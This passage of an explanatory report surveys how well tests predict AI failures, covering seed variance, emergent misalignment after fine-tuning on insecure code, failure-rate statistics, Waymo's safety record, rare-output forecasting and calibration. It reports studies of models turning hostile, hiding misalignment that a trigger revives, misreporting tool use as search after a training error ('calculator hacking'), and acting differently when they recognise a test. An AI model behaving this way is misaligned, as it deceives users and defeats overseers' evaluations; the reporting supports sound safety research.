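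Language models are much more consistent in other respects. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs across five model sizes and found that training went very similarly under different seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models from different seeds disagree about the next word. After diverging earlier in training, larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest did not. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds gave similar results on most of 3,264 combinations of grammar test and training set-up, and the few grammar tests where they disagreed more also tended to have low accuracy.

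These results are fairly consistent with each other. A large body of text contains so many examples of common words and constructions that almost any successful run has to treat them in much the same way. Rare cases constrain the weights less, so the seed has more influence on how a run treats them.

### How training on insecure code changed unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new examples. The most discussed case came from Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security flaws. The data contained no indication that the code was insecure.

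The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also suggested that a user bake antifreeze into muffins for her husband, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values. They found it by accident, after a model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100.

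*on emergent misalignment* quotes Evans's account of a survey the team ran before publishing. Researchers who did not know the results read a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, many people said the outcome was obvious. One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but had not predicted which answers would change or how.

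Control experiments gave some clues to the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the model appearing to give flawed code to an unsuspecting user, not on the flawed code alone.

One explanation is a form of underspecification, in which the training examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user". In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggests that training rewards malicious behaviour in code while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises researchers' argument that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better than the narrow one.

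In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the broad lesson inside the model by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They found a pattern that they call a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

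*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning mainly undoes earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found an equally strong effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account and argue that the effect is predictable. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how close a model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlation is strong, but the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up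 to 20 prompts, so it is better evidence about kinds of prompt than about single answers. To make such predictions, a developer would also need to have the prompts in advance and suspect that the fine-tuning could do harm.

Li and colleagues also rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers about half as often, on average, as models trained on the advice versions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect very sensitive to minor features of the data, including response length.

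The seed matters here too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned on both seeds, and three more on only one. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed a clear effect with one seed but no statistically significant effect with the other. Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

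Further training may hide the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misaligned answers after training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, where it would have looked much like a model that had never seen the insecure code. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled its earlier coding data, it again gave a substantial number of misaligned answers on two of the eight test questions.

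### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

Test scores can still be a useful guide to performance on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models on familiar data and on data from a different source. Better models on one were usually better on the other, and the relationship was often close to

Φ⁻¹(A_new) = m · Φ⁻¹(A_familiar) + c,

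where A is accuracy, m and c are constants for the pair of datasets, and Φ⁻¹ is a standard function that stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the points fall on a straight line. If m were 1 and c were −0.5, for example, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would get about 69% on the new data, and one with 98% would get about 94%.

Finding m and c in this way requires correct labels for the new data, which may be expensive or unavailable. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) avoids this by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows one with nearly the same m and c. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

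Agreement between models would be misleading by itself, because they can make the same mistakes. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of BiT copies agreed on about 75% of the images of objects in unusual settings, but the average copy classified only 52% correctly.

The accuracy line is consistent with the experiments with seeds. It describes models whose accuracy on familiar inputs varies widely, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 all scored about the same on ordinary photographs. A line would therefore predict almost the same accuracy on pixelated images for every copy and miss the differences between them. Its predictions would be quite good for objects in unusual settings, where the copies differed little.

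Even across models of different quality, the relationship can fail. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image distortions and for tissue samples from different hospitals. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one dataset and tested them on seven others. The task, which McCoy and colleagues had also used, was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion weights, scored 96.1% on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and 86.0% on another, but 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

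They then tested whether success on one unfamiliar dataset predicts success on another. For each checkpoint saved during fine-tuning, they used accuracy on familiar data to estimate accuracy on unfamiliar data, and recorded how far the actual result was above or below the estimate. A model that had learned a generally better method should have exceeded the estimate on several datasets at once. This sometimes happened, but for other pairs of datasets a better result on one went with a worse result on the other. The pattern varied from model to model and was no clearer in larger models. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a model that does well on one unfamiliar test will do well on the next.

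Both lines also require a collection of the new inputs, which must be labeled to measure accuracy but not to measure agreement. A developer can often collect inputs from a new camera or hospital before relying on the model. But if nobody has thought of a kind of input yet, developers have no collection of it on which to compare the models.

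## How well do tests before release predict failures in use?

A developer usually wants a test score to indicate how often the system will fail once people rely on it. The score predicts this better when the developer tries more inputs and when those inputs closely resemble the ones in use. Rare failures are hard to predict even if the resemblance is perfect, because estimating their rate takes a very large number of inputs.

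### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a developer tests it on n inputs picked independently from the distribution it will meet in use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

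(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three states that after n tests with no failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 3% after 100 tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. To show that a system fails at most once in a million inputs, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

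Passing every test only puts an upper bound on a system's failure rate. A system that passes 3,000 tests may never fail, or it may fail once in every 1,000 inputs, and the test results don't show which. For a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day, one failure in every 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures daily.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the model and runs the same tests again, a perfect score is much weaker evidence of reliability, because the developer has fitted the model to those tests. Strictly, the developer has to restart the count with new inputs.

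### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same equation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million, the number of miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

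Most people would want stronger evidence than that. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the rate is 20% lower than human drivers'.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
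| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better and allows a 20% chance of missing the difference. The distances are so long because precision depends on the number of failures counted. A count of x rare events typically varies by about √x, so measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² failures, or about 96. A safer car must drive farther to have 96 fatal accidents, so its death rate is harder to measure.

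### Why engineers don't certify aircraft by testing alone

Software engineers had made this argument about aircraft and other critical systems long before, in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) restates it with current figures. Failures that would bring down an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is more than 110,000 years, so even 1,000 copies of the system running continuously would take over a century to accumulate that many hours.

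The argument also covers how far ahead a clean record lets anyone predict. Suppose that engineers know nothing about a system beforehand and treat every failure rate λ (failures per hour) as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so a clean record of t hours makes high rates less plausible in that proportion. Averaging over all the rates gives the chance of surviving s more hours:

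t / (t + s).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is only one in eleven.

Airliners nevertheless have an excellent safety record, because engineers learn about their systems before testing them, by analysing the hazards, reviewing the design and checking the code against it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95% confident, before any testing, that a system contains no faults. Once the system has run for n hours without failure, these engineers can expect another 10n hours without failure.

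Most of that prediction comes from the confidence such engineers had before testing, which rests on understanding the design. They would already put the chance of failure at no more than 5%. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, n hours of testing without a failure reduce the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours to at most about 3.6%, so testing adds a little to that confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for trained models at present. They recommend placing simpler, well-understood systems around the model to catch its errors. This is difficult in a self-driving car, because a system that checks for other vehicles may itself need a trained model to detect them.

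Developers can also release a system gradually. With a new type of aircraft, engineers at first need confidence only in a small fleet's first year of flying, and that year's record then supports confidence in a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping based only on tests and accumulated experience, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs justified confidence from the start. Bootstrapping also exposes the first users to more risk than later ones.

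### What Waymo's record shows

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven enough miles to answer some of the questions that Kalra and Paddock considered out of reach in 2016. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

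Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large over so many miles. The comparison is less certain, because people often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also weights the human data towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

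The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars drove up to 2024. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars drove few miles, the rate was 4% higher. The study still relies on Waymo's own reports of its crashes and mileage, but it makes it unlikely that Waymo's method of counting produced the result.

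This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the table, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and even then it shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

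The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles would leave too few for each version, and most of the miles are recent. But the result is an average over past versions, and a new release could be better or worse. Waymo relies on separate checks of each release before it goes into use.

The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard to public safety and barred them from freeways.

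These incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed the injury rate even if it had included freeways. A car can therefore have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly drive into places where people are working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. The department found that the cars entered the closure despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

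Waymo had tested gradually. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company usually expands in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. But cones, signs, vehicles and workers are arranged differently at each construction closure, and a test course can reproduce only some of these arrangements.

The three cars at Burlingame also show a weakness in counting trials. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same place. If 1,000 such cars pass one closure safely, the result is closer to one successful trial than to 1,000. Large fleets accumulate miles faster than they encounter different situations.

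### When the test leaves something out

All these calculations assume that test inputs resemble inputs in use. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman imagines engineers who teach a car to avoid pedestrians using people in orange safety shirts. If the test pedestrians wear the same shirts, a car that has learned to recognise only the shirts will pass the test, which is another case of underspecification.

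We can calculate how much an omission matters. Let s be the share of inputs in use that belong to kinds absent from the test. The failure rate in use is then

R = (1 − s) · R_tested + s · R_untested.

The rule of three limits only R_tested, the failure rate on the kinds of input that were tested. If a system passes 3 million tests, R_tested is at most about one in a million. But if one input in 10,000 is of an untested kind and the system fails on half of those, the overall failure rate R is at least one in 20,000, or 50 times that limit. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the developer would have to show either that untested kinds make up less than a millionth of use or that the system handles most of them well.

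Koopman suggests that companies should argue explicitly for the first of these. A company that has simulated 10 billion miles, for example, could explain why any situation missing from the simulation would be very rare. This argument needs evidence about the world as well as the model, and that evidence can go out of date. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, accept that testers may be unable to cover all foreseeable conditions. They make approval depend on continued checks after release, because the model or its surroundings may change.

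### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether a system failed. With a language model, a developer can also measure how likely a particular failure was. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A developer can therefore learn that a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 9 million attempts without waiting for it to happen.

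Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than in testing. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the share S of queries scoring above ψ should follow a simple pattern among the highest scores:

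ln S(ψ) ≈ −a · ψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the worst one should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for p gives

−ln p_max ≈ C · n^(−1/a),

where C is e^(−b/a). As n grows, −ln p_max shrinks towards zero and the probability for the worst query climbs towards 1.

For example, suppose a is 4 and the worst query in a test of 1,000 has a −ln p of 16. Each time the number of queries grows sixteenfold, the worst query's −ln p halves.

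| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of the unwanted behaviour on that query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 16,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 256,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 4.1 million | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who only counted failures would almost certainly have seen none in the test. The extrapolation predicts that a few million queries will probably include one that often produces the behaviour.

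Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They compared forecasts from small sets of queries with measurements on sets up to 1,000 times larger. For misuse, 86% of forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Such forecasts are accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to certify a rate of one in a million.

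The forecast depends on the straight-line pattern continuing beyond the data. A different kind of query that triggers the behaviour through another mechanism could break that pattern without affecting the scores. The developer must also specify the behaviour in advance and have test queries that resemble the ones the system receives in use.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers who already have users can take test inputs from actual use. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes this approach. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, remove identifying details, and delete the old model's last reply. A new model then writes its own reply, which no user sees, and an automated grader checks it for unwanted behaviour.

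The method found a problem that nobody had designed a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the work to the user as a search. OpenAI traced this "calculator hacking" to a training error that rewarded superficial use of web tools. An artificial test would probably have missed it, because someone would have had to imagine the behavior first.

Replay makes the untested share s smaller but doesn't reduce it to zero, because people bring new tasks to a more capable model, and past conversations don't contain them. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old model's replies, so replay is most accurate for a single turn. For an agent, the developer must also simulate the tools, including how they would respond to actions the old model never took. The rule of three also still applies, so a replay of 100,000 independent conversations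 without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 100,000.

Waymo has used a related method to study deaths, which are too rare to compare on the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study gives good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that people cause. But it can't show how often the software would cause crashes, because the sample contains only situations in which human drivers failed.

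### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Replay and ordinary testing reveal failures only when they occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. They studied how often small language models, with up to four layers, would choose a particular next token when given random prompts from a precisely defined distribution. They used about 4 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 samples. At a probability of one in 100 million, plain sampling has less than one chance in 1,000 of producing the token even once in 65,536 samples.

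One solution is importance sampling, which makes rare inputs common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is how often a prompt occurs in the real distribution and Q(x) how often it occurs in the altered one, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ F(x) · P(x)/Q(x),

summed over N prompts from the altered distribution, where F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, each of which occurs independently in one prompt in 10,000. The failure rate is one in 100 million. If a developer independently puts each word into half the test prompts, the model will fail on about a quarter of them. Each word is now 5,000 times as common as before, so the developer counts each failure as only 1/5,000² of a failure, or 4 in 100 million. Multiplying this by a quarter gives the correct rate of one in 100 million, and the developer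 needs perhaps a few hundred tests to estimate it.

Knowing which words to make common is difficult. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the model more likely to produce the output in question. Gradients wouldn't help much if the trigger worked like a password, where a nearly correct guess has no more effect than a wrong one.

Their other approach runs the model on ordinary prompts, records the activity in the final layer, and splits each record into two parts. Treating the parts as independent, it combines each first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the rare token. With 65,536 runs, this gives over 4 billion combinations, and none of the original runs has to produce the token. The estimate becomes less reliable if the parts are not independent. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better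 than plain sampling.

These results are far from giving a failure rate for a working chatbot. A harmful answer is much harder to define than a single token, and the correction P(x)/Q(x) requires a formula for how often each prompt occurs, which nobody has for what people will ask.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may respond differently when its input looks like a test. If it does, its test results won't reliably predict how it behaves in use, even if the test covers the right subjects.

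Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 300 provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is therefore 3/300, or 1%, rather than the 3/3,000, or 0.1%, that the developer assumes. Even 1% is too optimistic if the 300 are the milder cases. They may well be, because a dramatic temptation is easier to recognise as artificial than a dull request.

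Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both, across 61 datasets. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models might not make this distinction unless asked.

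There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting, that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became less common if it mentioned a test and more common if it denied one. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

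Searching the chain of thought for such remarks gives only a minimum estimate of how often a model responds to signs of a test, because it can do so without writing about them. Making tests more realistic helps more directly. Replaying real conversations has another advantage here, because the prompts come from people with ordinary purposes. Realistic tests are harder to make for the most dangerous behaviours. A developer who wants to know whether an agent would misuse control of a power station can't let it try, and a simulated power station may contain details that reveal it is simulated.

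## Can a failure be predicted for a single input?

A failure rate covers many inputs together, but the operator (the person or organisation using the system) has to decide whether to let the system act on each input, such as a request or a camera image. A rough estimate of the chance of failure on that input can be enough to make this decision, even without a prediction of the exact output.

### Equally accurate cars that fail in different ways

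*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer a system whose failures they can foresee. Its example is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, that all score 62.5% on average over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. A's failures depend on the bends and B's on the fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Predicting the failures of C and D requires both variables, and simple formulas don't work well for E and F even with both.

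To simplify the example, suppose that five trips in eight are in clear weather and the rest are in fog. B completes every clear-weather trip and fails on every foggy one, while F fails on three trips in eight with no pattern. If the operator cancels B's trips on foggy days, B succeeds on every trip it makes. F still fails on three trips in eight, whichever ones the operator cancels. The paper calls the conditions in which people can predict a system's success its validity envelope. It calls a rule that stops the system from running outside those conditions a reject rule.

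The paper measures unpredictability by the average error of the best predictor in a chosen family. One suitable measure of error is the Brier score, (p − v)², where p is the predicted probability of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Anyone who checks for fog can predict B with zero error. The best forecast for F is 62.5% every time, which gives an average error of about 0.23. Without information about fog, B is just as unpredictable as F. Predictability also doesn't make a car safe, since one that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable.

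### Training a second model to predict the first

An assessor is a model that predicts whether another model will succeed on a given item. To train one, a developer runs the other model on many test items, records which it gets right, and uses the items and results as training examples. The assessor can then estimate the chance of success on a new item before the other model runs.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks). GPT-4o graded each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or natural science knowledge it requires. The main assessor used these grades and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Another assessor, a fine-tuned Llama model, used the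 question's text instead.

The table gives their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What the assessor had not seen in training | Scales, average | Question text, average | Scales, for GPT-4o | Scales, for o1 |
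|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

An assessor is also a trained model, so it does worse on inputs unlike its training data. A third type, which used numerical summaries of the words in each question, fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. Performance drops less with the scales, but they lose much of their advantage with o1, a reasoning model.

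*Nature* published a version of this study in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure may be the 0.88 in the table, which is an AUROC for familiar tasks, not the share of correct predictions.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied a similar idea to coding agents. They borrowed a formula from the design of school examinations,

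P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and if ability is 2 units higher, it is 88%. The researchers estimated β for new tasks from their features and reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 on four benchmarks.

An operator would probably do worse. Some of the features came from the reference solution and its tests, which nobody has for an unsolved bug. With only the problem statement, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. A predictor can also raise its score by distinguishing better agents from worse ones. One that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.66 to 0.73, but it would be useless to an operator with only one agent because it would give every task the same prediction.

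### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from the expected success rate over repeated attempts. Before a run, an operator can at best know the expected success rate.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined whether the early part of a run provides more information. They analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents, with many attempts at the same tasks. Attempts at a task usually ended the same way. In the largest collection, a predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.97 over all runs. This predictor gives a successful and a failed attempt at the same task the same estimate, so it can't distinguish them.

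The researchers then gave several predictors the first 20,000 tokens of each run. By that point, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had executed tests. Yet when the predictors compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, their AUROC was about 0.50. At 60,000 tokens, it had risen only to 0.56 in that collection, and 77% of the runs had already finished. The predictors were fairly simple (the largest was a language model with 0.6 billion weights), so a stronger one might find signs they missed.

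These results suggest that an operator should focus on judging the task before the run. That is difficult for a task nobody has tried, because there are no earlier attempts to count. The study's predictors reached only 0.56 to 0.62 from the task description alone.

### Asking the model about itself

An operator can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Its answers are calibrated if they match the results, so that it is right on 80% of the questions where it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

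ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3, which are now fairly old. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%.

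A well-calibrated model can still fail to give a useful warning. A model that gives 79% confidence for every question and gets 79% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Operators therefore need to check AUROC as well.

Agents have done poorly on both measures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

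| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the ranking and may have made it slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one case, the agent gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that looked reasonable but failed. When they instructed it to search for bugs instead, it found that another function would drop the new data, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

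Overconfidence also appears in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on computer-terminal tasks before acting. On the easier of two benchmarks, the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chances by 38 points.

An operator with records of similar tasks can correct a consistent overestimate. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard correction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. However, this kind of correction lowers the estimates without changing their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

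A model's confidence may also depend little on its own particular abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. When one model predicted that it would succeed and another did not, the difference barely indicated which would do better, once the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy. The models seem to estimate how hard a question is for language models in general. Such an estimate can still help an operator, but one from another model might be equally good.

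Some models become more cautious after failing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that it could complete about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and earned more, although it got no better at judging which ones it was more likely to complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

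### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, even if the model's confidence is unreliable.

Suppose a car's model divides its confidence at a junction among "stop", "give way" and "go". The operator accepts that the prediction set will miss the right answer 20% of the time, so α is 0.2.

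1. The operator collects junctions that the developer didn't use in training and for which the right answer is known. Here there are nine.
2. The score for each junction is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right answer. In order, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90.
3. With n scores, the operator computes (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if necessary. This is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-lowest score, 0.65, becomes the threshold.
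4. At a new junction, the set includes every answer whose score would be 0.65 or less, which means every answer with a confidence of at least 0.35.

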